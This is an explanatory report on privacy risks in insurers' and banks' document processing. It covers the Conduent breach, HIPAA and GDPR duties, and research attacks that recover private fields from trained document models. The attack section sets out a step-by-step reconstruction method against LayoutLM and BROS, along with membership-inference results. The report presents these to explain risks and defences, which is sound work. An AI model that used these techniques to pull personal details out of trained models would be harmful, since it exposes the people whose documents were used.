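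The objection is weaker for people who act from convenience, which is how Westhoeve explains the Eindhoven uploads. Someone who uploads a file because ChatGPT is already open in the browser may not bother to send it home first, especially if an approved assistant is just as easy to reach. A block without a replacement is more likely to fail, because people still have the work that made the chatbot attractive. Similarly, after a Dutch care provider lost an unsecured memory stick with data on 25 years of clients, the regulator, the AP, advised organisations that ban memory sticks to explain the risks and offer safe alternatives.

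Dutch public bodies are building approved alternatives to public chatbots. NL Digital Government reports that their generative AI applications rose from 8 to 81 in a year, led by councils' chatbots and internal assistants. More officials therefore have an approved tool, but the figures don't measure whether fewer of them use public chatbots.

Monitoring has the best supporting evidence, because it revealed the breach at the authority in New South Wales and the scale of the problem in Eindhoven. But in both cases it found files only after they had been uploaded. It also creates its own privacy risk, since software that inspects uploads for personal data has to read what employees send and may store another copy of the case file.

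Download limits reduce exposure whether staff upload a file through the office network or a phone. Caseworkers need to open individual applications but rarely need to export thousands at once. If the database in New South Wales had let the temporary worker export only 20 cases at a time, a single upload could have exposed at most 20 households.

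## A breach at a claims and mail processor for insurers and state agencies

Intruders broke into the network of Conduent, an American company that handles mail, claims and payments for insurers and state agencies, and copied files containing details of about 62 million people. They had access from 21 October 2024 until Conduent discovered them on 13 January 2025. In the Eindhoven and New South Wales cases, by contrast, workers sent the case files out themselves.

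Conduent sells document AI and uses cloud computing, but it does not blame either for the breach. Its 2025 annual report to the American securities regulator, *Form 10-K*, describes unauthorised access to "a limited portion" of its systems but does not explain how the intruders got in. The case matters for document AI because many insurers had sent their documents to the same processor.

### What a mail contractor knows

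In 2025, Conduent sorted more than 14 billion documents and claims. Its clients include nine of the ten largest American health insurers and seven of the ten largest banks. It also processed over 454 million claims for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action* (Coker, 2026) lists printing, mailroom work, document processing and payment checks among Conduent's services.

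According to UT Arlington's *BCBSTX Data Breach* (2025), a notice to staff at the public university, Conduent printed and mailed "explanation of benefits" statements for two of the university system's health plans. Insurers send these statements after a claim to show what treatment someone had, who provided it and how much the insurer paid. A printing contractor can therefore hold years of someone's medical history even though it makes no decisions about their care.

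According to Coker, the stolen files could contain people's names, home addresses, birth dates, Social Security numbers, and medical and health insurance information, though not necessarily all of these for each person. By February 2026, HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, had named Humana, Premera Blue Cross and the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers in Texas, Montana and Illinois among the affected clients. It also reported that the breach affected 17,000 employees of Volvo Group North America.

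Many people were several steps removed from Conduent. A Texas teacher's health plan, for example, comes through the state's teacher retirement system, which hires an insurer to run it, and the insurer hired Conduent. Teacher Retirement System of Texas' *Letter from Conduent* names Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas, the plans' current administrator, and Humana, the previous one. Changing insurers therefore did not remove the old insurer's records from Conduent's files.

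Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas told Becker's that the incident had not affected its own systems (*State attorney general to investigate BCBS Texas over data breach*). This made little difference to its members, because the insurer had given Conduent the information needed to print their statements.

### Nine months before the letters

Conduent noticed the intrusion because some of its systems stopped working. It restored them within days, but Yahoo Finance's *Conduent warns of further financial fallout from cyberattack* reports that child support payments in Wisconsin were temporarily disrupted. A ransomware gang called SafePay claimed to have taken 8.5 terabytes of data. Conduent wrote in its annual report that it had found no personal information from the breach on the dark web. As with the flood victims' spreadsheet, this does not rule out that the thieves kept copies or sold them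 privately.

Letters to the people affected began going out in October 2025, nine months after the breach was discovered. Conduent says that the files were complex and that it had to hire data-mining specialists to find the personal information in them. It did not tell clients which of their members were affected until this analysis was done. UT Arlington posted its notice on 27 October, just over a year after the intruders first got in.

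Conduent's business includes indexing documents, but it evidently had no quick way to look up whose details were in a stolen file. A processor could keep a list of the clients and people in each file and store it separately. The list would need protection too, but it could cut the analysis after a breach from months to days. Before signing a contract, clients could also test how long the processor takes to identify everyone in a named file.

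The count of victims rose as more notices went out. DiCello Levitt (2025), a law firm for the plaintiffs, put it at over 10.5 million in December 2025. It passed 25 million by February 2026 and was about 62 million in the settlement papers of October 2026. Early totals in such cases are best read as minimums, because a processor's clients may report separately and at different times.

Paylogix, which manages employee benefits for employers and insurers, took about as long to disclose a breach. Greig (2026), in *Employee benefits platform Paylogix says hackers stole financial and health data*, reports that hackers took its files in November 2025 and that it notified several state regulators the following August. That breach affected tens of thousands of people, so notice can be slow even when the number of victims is relatively small.

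### The investigation and the settlement

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into the breach in February 2026. KXXV, a local television station, reports that the breach exposed data on about 4 million Texans, including Medicaid recipients. According to MLex's *Texas launches investigation into Conduent cyberattack* (2026), Paxton demanded records from both Conduent and Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas, to find out what the insurer had done to protect the information. The FTC asked Ascension the same question about OpticsML.

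Coker reports that the breach ranks third among healthcare breaches, behind those at the payment processor Change Healthcare, which affected more than 192 million people, and the insurer Anthem, which affected 78.8 million. Paxton was therefore wrong to call it likely the largest breach in American history.

People who received letters also sued, and a federal court in New Jersey combined most of the cases. On 16 October 2026, Conduent agreed to pay $80 million, about $1.29 per person, without admitting fault. *Conduent $80M Data Breach Settlement Not Yet Approved* (Levine, 2026) reports that the lawyers may ask for up to 34 per cent of the fund, which would leave $52.8 million, or 85 cents per person, for everything else. Anyone with documented losses from fraud or identity theft could claim up to $3,500.

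The judge did not approve the agreement when he considered it on 22 October. He wanted to know how strong the claims were, how large the total damages might be and how much cash the plaintiffs had given up in return for monitoring services. He also noted that the draft notices were only in English. The plaintiffs had until 5 November to supply more material.

The settlement divides people according to how Conduent stored their data. About 40 million people had data in complex backup files that outsiders could not readily use, and they would get a year of credit monitoring. The other 22 million, whose data was in readily accessible files, would get a year of medical data monitoring and could also claim a share of any remaining cash.

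Treating the second group as more exposed is reasonable, since a thief can search a plain table in seconds. But Conduent's specialists identified the people in the backup files, and a thief with similar skills and enough time might do the same. A year of monitoring is also short for people whose Social Security numbers and diagnoses will still be valid in ten years.

Conduent expects no material effect on its finances, partly because it has cyber insurance. The whole settlement equals less than 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $3.04 billion. If the settlement stands, losing clients would probably cost the company more than paying the victims.

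### Ten archives or one

Suppose ten insurers each hold records on one million people, and each archive has a 2 per cent chance of a breach in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none is breached in a given year is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one breach is about 18 per cent. A typical breach exposes the records of one million people.

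If the insurers instead move all their records to one processor that is as secure as each of them was, the chance of a breach falls to 2 per cent, but a breach now exposes ten million people. The average number of people exposed is 200,000 a year in both cases.

In practice, however, an insurer that hires a processor usually keeps its own archive as well. The processor's copy then adds to the risk:

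| Arrangement | Chance of any breach in a year | Average number of exposures a year | Largest single breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate archives | 18% | 200,000 | 1 million people |
| One shared archive | 2% | 200,000 | 10 million people |
| Ten archives and a processor's copy | 20% | 400,000 | 10 million people |

The usual defence of outsourcing is that a large specialist can afford better security than a small insurer. If the processor's chance of a breach were only 0.5 per cent, its copy would add 50,000 exposures a year instead of 200,000. But a large processor is a more attractive target, because a criminal who gets in once can threaten many companies. The example also assumes that one intrusion exposes everything, whereas the intruders at Conduent took files relating to only some of the company's clients.

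Better security makes a breach less likely, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data an intruder could take in the worst case. To reduce that amount, the processor has to hold less data or divide what it holds. It could keep each client's files under separate logins and encryption keys, so that one stolen password does not open all of them. It could also delete its copy once the job is done. If a printing company erased statements 30 days after mailing them, an intruder who stayed for twelve weeks could take about four months of statements, but none from earlier years.

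### What insurers send to language models

Insurers can also use a language model in the cloud without handing the whole task to a processor. viesure, the innovation centre of the Austrian insurer Wiener Städtische, introduced such a system for claims in early 2026. The main account is *Secure by design*, a customer story that Google Cloud publishes to promote its services, so it presents the system favourably.

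viesure first planned to check whether invoices were plausible. When the team watched claims handlers at work, it found that they spent 40 per cent of their time just sifting through information. The resulting Smart Claim Assistant sends all the documents in a claim to Google's Gemini models, which produce a summary of the case on one screen. It does not recommend a decision. Before refusing a claim, staff must read the original documents and not just the summary.

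A second tool reads identity documents for life insurance. It identifies the type of document by comparing it with known examples, extracts the details with Gemini and checks them against the machine-readable lines on passports and identity cards. viesure reports 96 per cent accuracy.

The files include health data, which viesure protects in two main ways. It encrypts stored files with its own key, and Christian Reither, viesure's head of technology, says this means Google has no access to them. He also says the model processes documents briefly in the memory of processors in Europe and does not retain them.

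The first claim holds at most for stored files, because Google's machines must process a medical report in decrypted form for Gemini to summarise it. The second claim also has an exception, because Google's general cloud contract allows abuse logging. An insurer that wants to repeat Reither's promise to its own customers should check whether its contract rules out this logging.

The insurer keeps claimants' data even if the model retains none of it. viesure plans to use the structured data from the assistant to find patterns, validate invoices and score how complex claims are. Scattered letters and reports become a summary of someone's injuries, treatment and costs, which helps the claims handler but would also help an intruder who obtained a handler's login. The summaries therefore need their own deletion date and access limits.

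Documents may also reach a language model through a contractor. Conduent reports more than 20 priority uses for generative AI and works with Microsoft on some of its AI projects. An insurer that has carefully chosen its own cloud model should also ask its processors which models they use and whether they send members' documents to those models.

### Medical records in a car insurance file

Insurers need health data whenever they pay for an injury, an illness or a death. After a car crash, the insurer may receive an emergency department report, X-ray results and a physiotherapist's notes so it can work out how much to pay. The injured person may be a pedestrian who has never bought a policy from the insurer. A life insurer may ask for medical records before it sells a policy and for the cause of death when it pays out.

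In the United States, the law treats the same medical report differently depending on who holds it. The main federal law on health privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health plans, most healthcare providers and companies that convert health data between formats. It also applies to their contractors, but not to most other insurers:

| Type of insurance | Medical papers it may receive | Does HIPAA cover the insurer in this role? |
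|---|---|---|
| Health insurance and Medicaid | Bills, diagnoses, prescriptions | Yes |
| Car and liability insurance | Injury reports, including those of strangers | No |
| Workers' compensation | Accident reports, assessments of fitness for work | No |
| Disability income insurance | Psychiatric and other specialist reports | No |
| Life insurance | Medical histories, death certificates | No |

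HIPAA requires a hospital to protect a discharge summary, but it does not cover the copy a car insurer holds after the patient authorises the hospital to send it. A processor that works for both health and car insurers may therefore hold two copies of the same page under different rules. Conduent owned a business that handled casualty claims, which often involve injuries, until selling it in 2024.

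### What American law asks of an insurer's contractor

Under HIPAA, a contractor that handles health data for a health plan is a business associate. The plan and the contractor must sign an agreement that limits how the contractor may use the data. It must also require the contractor to protect the data, report breaches and impose the same limits on its subcontractors. When the contract ends, the contractor must return or destroy the data if feasible. Since 2013, federal regulators have also been able to penalise contractors directly.

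The contractor must analyse the risks to electronic health data and protect that data with measures such as staff training, locked premises and access controls. The health plan should generally disclose only the minimum that the task requires. A printing company needs a member's address and the contents of the statement, but rarely a Social Security number.

At the time of the Conduent breach, HIPAA required a health plan to get a written promise from its contractors to protect health information, and to act if it learned of a serious violation, but it did not require the plan to inspect them. A plan could therefore comply while knowing little about a contractor's network, much as Ascension knew little about OpticsML's.

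A contractor that discovers a breach must tell the health plan without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The plan then has up to 60 days to tell the people affected. If the contractor legally acts as the plan's agent, the plan's 60 days start when the contractor discovers the breach. Otherwise they start when the plan learns of it, so the two periods can total 120 days.

Even a 120-day period counted from 13 January 2025 would have ended on 13 May, about five months before the first letters. The federal health department has explained that the period starts when a company learns of an incident, not when it finishes investigating, though Conduent can point to the difficulty of the files. The law also allows a delay if the police ask for one. Conduent informed federal law enforcement but does not give this as the reason for the wait. Whether it broke the rule also depends on when it first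 warned each client, and its annual report gives no dates for those warnings.

HIPAA gives individuals no right to sue, so people seeking compensation must sue on other grounds, such as negligence. State attorneys general can enforce the act. Law360's *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ* reports that three of them reached a settlement of up to $10 million in November 2026 over a breach of medical data on 13.3 million people. That is at most 75 cents per person, less than in the proposed Conduent settlement.

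State insurance laws fill part of the gap that HIPAA leaves. The FTC's Safeguards Rule does not apply to insurers, because Congress left their supervision to the states. In 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, made up of state regulators, adopted a model law on data security, and more than 20 states have since passed versions of it. The model law covers car, life and disability insurers as well as health insurers, and protects both health and financial information. New York has a separate regulation with similar aims.

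Under the model law, an insurer must assess its risks, maintain a written security programme, choose contractors with care and require them to protect its data. It must also report a serious incident to the state regulator within 72 hours. The contractor is bound mainly by its contract with the insurer. If the breach happens at a contractor, the 72 hours start only once the insurer knows about it, so a processor that spends months analysing stolen files before warning its clients can also delay notice to the regulator.

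An insurer can close this gap with a contract that requires the processor to send a first warning within a day or two of any intrusion, even if it doesn't yet know whose files were taken. The insurer could then alert its regulator, stop sending new documents and tell its members to watch for fraud while the analysis continues.

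## Experiments that recover private details from trained document models

An insurer can delete a claim file and require its processor to do the same, but a model trained on the file may still hold details from it. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its output matches the correct answers for a set of examples. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set, such as a bank's own payslips, to adapt an existing model to one task. The parameters should encode general patterns, for example that net pay usually appears near the bottom of the page. They can also encode particular details, such as one employee's salary. Researchers call this memorisation.

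An attacker has to run a model and infer private details from its behaviour, because nobody can search its parameters for a name the way an intruder could search OpticsML's text archive. However, more people may have access to the model than had access to the files. A vendor whose terms allow it to fine-tune a model on one insurer's claims may offer the same model to other customers.

Researchers at Crédit Agricole, a French bank, and the engineering school École Polytechnique carried out one of the first attacks on document models. Dentan, Paran and Shabou (2024), in *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models*, distinguish privacy attacks by what the attacker already has:

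| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns | Example with a mortgage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model and a complete document | Whether the document was in the training set | This payslip was among the training files |
| Reconstruction | The model and a document with a part missing | The missing part | The income masked on a tax form |
| Extraction | Only the model | Any training data it reproduces | Account numbers of unknown borrowers |

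Membership inference can reveal private information even though the attacker already holds the document. For example, if a bank trained a model only on the files of customers in arrears, anyone who could show that a payslip was in the training set would learn that its owner had missed payments.

### Filling in a masked field

Dentan and colleagues attacked two models that work from OCR output, BROS and the original LayoutLM, a predecessor of LayoutLMv3. Some versions also used the page image. They fine-tuned the models on FUNSD, a public collection of 199 scanned forms from the tobacco industry, and SROIE, a public collection of 626 scanned receipts. Each target model was trained on either 75 of the forms or 263 of the receipts, and the attacker could use a separate set of similar size to prepare.

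The attacker holds the model's parameters and a training document with one field masked in both the text and the image. The aim is to find the most probable filling:

> f̂ = argmax P(f | d, y, θ), over all sequences f of k tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and "argmax" means the option with the highest value. The attacker considers every sequence f with the right number of tokens, k, and picks the one most likely to be the original, given the masked document d, its known labels y and the model's parameters θ. A label might mark the masked field as a company name, for example.

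Nobody can test every sequence. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a field of eight tokens has more than 10³⁵ possible fillings. The researchers therefore worked from left to right and treated the probability of the whole field as a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

> P(f | d, y, θ) ≈ P(v₁ | d, y, θ) × P(v₂ | d, y, v₁, θ) × … × P(vₖ | d, y, v₁, …, vₖ₋₁, θ)

One field they recovered was the company name on a receipt, "guardian health and beauty sdn bhd", which has eight tokens. In outline, the attack on such a field works like this:

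1. A helper model, trained on the attacker's own receipts, proposes 128 plausible tokens for the first gap. Without this step, the attack tends to favour absurd words, such as "paranoia" in a date field.
2. The attacker puts each candidate into the gap, runs the target model and measures its loss, which is the error of its output against the known labels. The loss should be especially low for the token that stood there during training.
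3. The attacker combines the helper's scores with the losses and draws a token, in this case "guardian".
4. With "guardian" in place, the attacker repeats the procedure for the second gap, and so on to the eighth.

In the combined attack, the attacker makes eight attempts at each field. The attacker then uses a membership inference score, which can compare the target model's probabilities with the helper's, to select the best attempt for each field and rank the fields by how likely those attempts are to be correct.

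### What 4.1 and 22.5 per cent measure

The attack worked best overall against a BROS model trained on the forms, where it recovered 4.1 per cent of the fields perfectly, or about 32 of 777. Some fields are easy to guess from the rest of a form, so the researchers also tried the attack with public information alone, which recovered 0.77 per cent, or about six fields.

The figure of 22.5 per cent comes from a different model, a LayoutLM trained on the receipts. The attacker ranked the answers for 791 fields by confidence and looked only at the top 5 per cent, which was 40 fields. Nine of these answers were perfect, compared with one of 40 without access to the target model. The figure therefore measures how often the attacker's most confident answers are right, not how much of the training data was recovered. The nine fields are about 1 per cent of the total, and across all the fields the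 same attack got 3.2 per cent right. The ranking still makes the attack more dangerous, because a criminal with a thousand possible account numbers can use it to choose which ones to try.

Both models had been trained to fill in masked words, which is almost exactly what the attacker wants them to do. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a real-world setting and say they included it for comparison. Against models trained to extract fields, as a bank would train them, the attack at best recovered 2.0 per cent of all fields, and 15 per cent of the most confident answers (six of 40) were correct. These figures are a better guide for a bank, though they are the best of many combinations. The attack did poorly against most of the BROS models trained for practical tasks, perhaps because the researchers had tuned it on LayoutLM.

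### What the attacker needs

The attack requires the model's parameters, which a customer of a cloud service does not normally have. A thief might have them, or a company that installs a vendor's model on its own servers, or anyone if the developer publishes the model. Dentan and colleagues advise organisations not to publish models trained on sensitive data. They also advise those that offer a model online to hide its confidence scores and block repeated queries about similar pages.

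The attacker must also have a copy of the training document with only the target field missing. The researchers call this uncommon, but an organisation creates this situation if it shares redacted documents and also releases a model trained on the originals. The number of tokens in the missing field is easier to work out if the field has a fixed format, such as a card number.

The helper model also needs similar documents. When the researchers removed restaurant receipts from its training set, the attack worked about as well as before. It became weaker when they removed all receipts from 2018, about half the set, and failed when they trained the helper on forms instead of receipts. An attacker may therefore find it harder to recover fields from payslips than from shop receipts, which are easier to collect. The attack needs little computing power. An average experiment took about 21 hours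 on a tenth of one Nvidia A100 processor.

Memorisation often accompanies overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, but memorisation can start earlier. In a test on the forms, the attack outperformed the public-information baseline from the 12th pass through the training set, while the model's loss on new documents kept falling until the 60th. Stopping before the model overfitted would not have prevented the leak, although further training made the attack more successful.

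The evidence on duplicates is weaker. A model memorises repeated text more easily, so the researchers checked a few documents by hand for duplicates. They noticed some among the receipts and none among the forms. Most of the perfect reconstructions they list came from details that occurred once. A detail can therefore be reconstructed after a single appearance, but these findings don't show how much duplicates contributed overall.

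Page images also made the attack more effective. Among LayoutLM models trained to fill in masked words, the attack beat the baseline by an average of 30 per cent when the model used images and 8 per cent when it used only text and layout. When the researchers replaced the images with random noise, the 30 per cent advantage fell to 4 per cent.

### Invoices and other companies' details

A user can also receive memorised details without attempting an attack. Tito and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions about invoices, then asked it for tax and registration numbers on invoices that did not contain them. Its most frequent answer to the tax question, given 280 times, was the tax number of Airborne Express, a courier company whose invoices were in the training set. In an accounts system, such an answer would be wrong and would also disclose another company's tax number. The same fault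 in a benefits office could put one claimant's National Insurance number in another's record.

The researchers also tested the model on new invoices from suppliers in the training set. They blurred the supplier's name in the image, deleted it from the text and asked the model to supply it. The model gave the exact name for 3.6 per cent of 1,333 invoices, compared with 0.2 per cent for suppliers it had not trained on. For email addresses, the rate was 13 per cent, though on only 133 invoices. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no correct names in this test, so it must have learned them from the invoices used for fine-tuning.

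A membership inference attack correctly identified whether a supplier was in the training set up to 67 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. This is too unreliable to prove a business relationship, but a competitor might still find it useful.

### Asking for an answer that is no longer on the page

In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) used only a model's answers, not its parameters. They took a page from the training data, covered the answer to a training question with a white box, and asked the model the question again. They call this extraction, but it is reconstruction by the Crédit Agricole study's definitions, because the attacker has the rest of the page.

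A model could also answer correctly from general knowledge or a clue elsewhere on the page. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of each model without the 4,654 test questions, and counted an answer as memorised only if the first copy gave it and the second did not.

Donut, a model that reads pages without separate OCR, memorised 63 of the answers when trained on images at the highest resolution and 756 at the lowest. This is probably because a model can't read small print in a shrunken image, so it can reduce its errors only by storing the answers. Shrinking scans to save computing costs may therefore make a model less private. The recovered details included people's names, travel destinations and ticket numbers, and some of these details appeared only once in the training set.

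PaLI-3, the largest and most accurate of the models, memorised far less than the others, and at the highest resolution it revealed no personal details. The researchers attribute this to its much broader initial training, which made memorisation less necessary.

An attacker can extract memorised answers without a perfect copy of the page. Donut still gave 26 memorised answers after the researchers removed all the text from the images, though few of these were unique personal details. It gave four memorised answers when they paired the question with an unrelated page. Rewording the question reduced the leak but did not stop it.

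The most effective defence was to add copies of the training pages with the answers blanked out and teach the model to reply that the answer was not present. This cut the memorised answers to two for Donut and none for the other models, and made all the models slightly more accurate on new documents. It would also suit a claims system, which should report a missing date instead of supplying one. But Pinto and colleagues warn that a better attack might get around the defence, and that the reply might reveal that a page was in the training set.

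### Testing whether one document was in the training set

Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues (2025), in *DocMIA*, tried to identify individual documents in a model's training set. They trained the model a little further on the questions about each document and measured how far its parameters moved. The parameters should move less for a document from the original training set, because the model already fits it. An attacker who sees only the model's answers first trains a second model to imitate them, then applies the same method to that model.

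The researchers tried to tell 300 training documents from 300 others. They classified about 82 per cent correctly without seeing the parameters of the model, a version of Donut. That is only slightly better than the 80.5 per cent achieved by a much simpler test, which checked how accurately the model answered questions about each document. The new method had a clearer advantage when false alarms were limited to 3 per cent of the other documents, or nine. It then found 69 of the 300 training documents, while the best simple test found 47.

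This attack is also easier because the attacker already has the document, the exact training questions and the correct answers. When the questions were reworded, accuracy on Donut fell to about 68 per cent, even when the attacker could see the model's parameters. A law firm or bank auditing its own model has all this information, so the method may be more practical for an auditor than for an attacker.

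The models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most had far fewer parameters than the general models now used for much of the work. Their leakage rates are therefore not estimates for a model that a bank fine-tunes in 2026. PaLI-3's result gives some reason to expect less memorisation from better models, but a bank can find out how much its own model leaks only by running such attacks on it before release.

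### Training without pooling the files

Federated learning lets several banks train a shared model without giving one another their customers' files. A central server sends the model to each bank, which trains it on its own documents and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server averages these changes before starting the next round.

Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues (2024), in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, describe PFL-DocVQA, a contest that simulated federated learning among ten companies that received invoices from different suppliers. Federated learning can reduce accuracy only slightly. On these invoices, Tito and colleagues got 79.3 per cent of answers right with it and 81.8 per cent with all the files in one place. Saifullah and colleagues found a larger loss with more participants on the FUNSD forms, where their F1 score fell from 90.2 out of 100 to 88.5 with two participants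 and 84.4 with 16.

Federated learning keeps the files at each bank, but details from them can still leak. Tobaben and colleagues point out that the server or another participant may be able to reconstruct training data from the parameter changes. The finished model can also memorise details. In a comparison by Tito and colleagues, an attacker identified suppliers in the training data 62 per cent of the time from the federated model and 65 per cent from the ordinary one.

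### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. During training, the software calculates the change that each record would make to the parameters, shrinks any change above a set size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The formal guarantee is:

> P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ R) + δ

Here M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one record, and R is any set of possible trained models. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability that training produces a model in R by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection.

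The scale is easy to misread because epsilon is an exponent. At an epsilon of 1, the factor is about 2.7. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with even odds that someone's file was in the training set can become at most 73 per cent sure. At an epsilon of 8, the factor is about 2,981 and the limit rises to 99.97 per cent.

Real attacks fall well short of this worst case. At an epsilon of 8, the F1 score of Nguyen and colleagues' attacks on Donut dropped from about 74 to between 55 and 56, not far above random guessing. In Tito and colleagues' test with hidden supplier names, the recovery rate fell from 3.6 to 0.03 per cent. An epsilon of 8 therefore stopped most of the leakage that these researchers could measure, but the formula guarantees little protection against a much better attack.

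### Whose data the guarantee covers

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Saifullah and colleagues counted each training example as a record, and they split longer documents into examples of up to 128 tokens, so 149 forms became 389 examples. A form split in two has a weaker guarantee than an unsplit one because the epsilons add up. If each piece has an epsilon of 8, the whole form has an epsilon of 16, and the factor rises from about 2,981 to almost nine million.

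The PFL-DocVQA competition protected each supplier as a whole, including all of its invoices. This suits a business that wants to hide who its suppliers are. A bank would more naturally protect each customer, including all of that customer's documents. Even then, a landlord named in the statements of 20 tenants would have less protection than each tenant.

Protecting a larger unit generally requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. The table shows accuracy for the invoices and F1 scores for the other collections, on a scale of 0 to 100. A dash means the researchers did not report that setting.

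| Documents | Protected unit | No differential privacy | ε = 20 | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFL-DocVQA invoices, files in one place | Supplier | 81.8 | – | 60.1 | 54.2 |
| PFL-DocVQA invoices, federated | Supplier | 79.3 | – | 58.6 | 50.6 |
| FUNSD forms | Training example | 90.2 | 80.1 | 78.2 | – |
| SROIE receipts | Training example | 92.5 | 79.7 | 77.2 | – |
| WildReceipts receipts | Training example | 93.0 | 85.9 | 81.0 | – |
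| DocILE business documents | Training example | 80.3 | 73.2 | 69.9 | – |

The invoice figures are baselines from Tito and colleagues, several of whom organised the competition, not the entrants' results. The privacy track asked teams to improve accuracy at an epsilon of 1, 4 or 8. Each team had to prove its privacy guarantee mathematically, and the organisers checked the proofs by hand. By the end of May 2024, the track had received six submissions, compared with 13 for a track on reducing how much data participants exchange.

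Training with an epsilon of 8 raised the error rate on the invoices from 18 to 40 per cent. A company that corrected the errors by hand would need more reviewers, so more people would see the pages. But the model's error rate was 62 per cent before it trained on any invoices, so the private version kept half of the improvement.

Poor training settings can increase the accuracy lost to differential privacy. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Donut with an epsilon of 8, its score, which gives credit for answers close to the correct text, fell from 50.1 to 19.2. They used batches of 16 examples, whereas Saifullah and colleagues got their best results with batches of a tenth to a third of the training set. A larger batch spreads the same noise over more examples, so Donut might have done better with one.

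### Models that never train on the documents

None of these attacks can recover a customer's payslip from a model that never trained on it. When a bank sends the payslip to a fixed model, it affects the answer to that request but not the model's parameters. The bank still has to deal with logs and stored copies. Fine-tuning on invented documents also avoids the problem, if the invented details do not come from real files. For example, John Hancock's small cheque-reading model was trained on synthetic cheques, so it had no real customer's cheque to memorise.

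Even without further training, a model can disclose real documents that an organisation puts in its prompts. An insurer might include several completed claims with every request so that the model copies their format. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda and colleagues, 2023) describes how a malicious user could write a request that makes the model repeat such examples. A system that looks up old files to help answer new questions carries the same risk.

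One way to protect private examples in a prompt is to divide them into separate groups, ask the model the same question with each group, and combine the answers with added noise so that no single example decides the result. Researchers tested this on text classification, document questions and conversation summaries. When the model classified short texts as positive or negative, accuracy at an epsilon of 3 was 95.8 per cent, the same as without the protection. But the method requires several model requests for every answer. An insurer that only wants to show the model a format can avoid both the extra requests and the leak by writing a few fictional claims.

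## What European and British data protection law asks of providers

Companies that read documents for banks, insurers and public bodies have duties of their own under the GDPR, and regulators can fine them directly. The articles discussed here are almost identical in the EU and British versions of the GDPR. EU banks and insurers must also follow a separate law on technology suppliers, and some document tools will come under the strictest rules of the EU's AI Act from December 2027.

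Suppose a Belgian insurer hires a cloud company, ClaimRead, to extract fields from 300,000 claims a year. One claim comes from Anna, who broke her wrist in a car crash and sent in a hospital report and a physiotherapist's bill. ClaimRead rents its servers from a hosting company and sends difficult pages to a language-model company. The insurer is the controller, ClaimRead is its processor, and the other two companies are sub-processors.

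### The contract, clause by clause

Article 28 of the GDPR lets the insurer hire only a processor that offers sufficient guarantees of lawful and secure processing. The written contract between them must describe the purpose and duration of the work, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. For ClaimRead, the contract should mention health data and people who are not customers, such as a pedestrian hurt in a crash.

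The contract must limit ClaimRead to the insurer's documented instructions, such as extracting the provider, date and amount from each bill and returning them. ClaimRead may depart from those instructions only where EU or national law requires it to, and must warn the insurer at once if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. Everyone at ClaimRead who can open a claim, including temporary workers who correct misread fields, must be under a duty of confidentiality.

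The security clause refers to Article 32, which requires measures that match the risk, such as encryption and regular testing. Article 32 also applies to ClaimRead directly, so a contract that never mentioned passwords, like Ascension's with OpticsML, would not excuse the company for leaving a server open.

ClaimRead needs the insurer's written permission to use sub-processors. The insurer can approve each sub-processor separately or give general permission, in which case ClaimRead must tell the insurer about changes in advance so that it can object. ClaimRead must impose the same data protection duties on each sub-processor, and it remains fully liable to the insurer if one of them fails to meet those duties.

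If Anna asks for a copy of her data, the insurer has to answer, normally within a month, and ClaimRead has to help. This is easy if ClaimRead deletes each page after returning the results. If it keeps transcripts and logs, it needs a way to find the ones that contain her data.

At the end of the contract, ClaimRead must delete or return all the data, whichever the insurer chooses, unless a law requires it to keep them. Article 28 sets no deadline for deletion during the contract. An insurer that wants pages deleted after 24 hours has to put that in its instructions.

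Finally, ClaimRead must give the insurer the information it needs to check compliance, and must allow audits and inspections.

### Which duties fall on whom

| Subject | The insurer | ClaimRead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (Articles 6 and 9) | Needs one for handling the claims | Needs none of its own while it follows instructions |
| Informing claimants (13 and 14) | Tells them who receives their data and why | Has no direct duty |
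| Sub-processors (28) | Authorises them | Gets permission and passes on the same duties |
| Records of processing (30) | Keeps its own | Keeps its own |
| Security (32) | Directly responsible | Directly responsible |
| Data breach (33 and 34) | Tells the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk to people is unlikely; tells claimants if the risk is high | Tells the insurer without undue delay |
| Impact assessment (35) | Writes it | Supplies information |

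If ClaimRead discovers an intruder at 9 a.m. on Monday and tells the insurer at 3 p.m., the insurer normally has until 3 p.m. on Thursday to notify the regulator. The insurer can send an incomplete report first and add details later. The GDPR does not set a fixed number of hours for ClaimRead to tell the insurer, so many contracts set a limit of 24 or 48.

The insurer also has to write the data protection impact assessment, because it chose to send medical papers to a cloud service. It needs ClaimRead's help to do this well, since only ClaimRead knows where it caches pages and which ones it sends to the language-model company.

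The GDPR lets Anna sue either the insurer or ClaimRead for compensation, whereas HIPAA gives American patients no right to sue. ClaimRead is liable only if it broke a processor's duties or ignored the insurer's lawful instructions. If it is liable, it may have to pay Anna the full amount and then recover part of it from the insurer.

### The companies behind the provider

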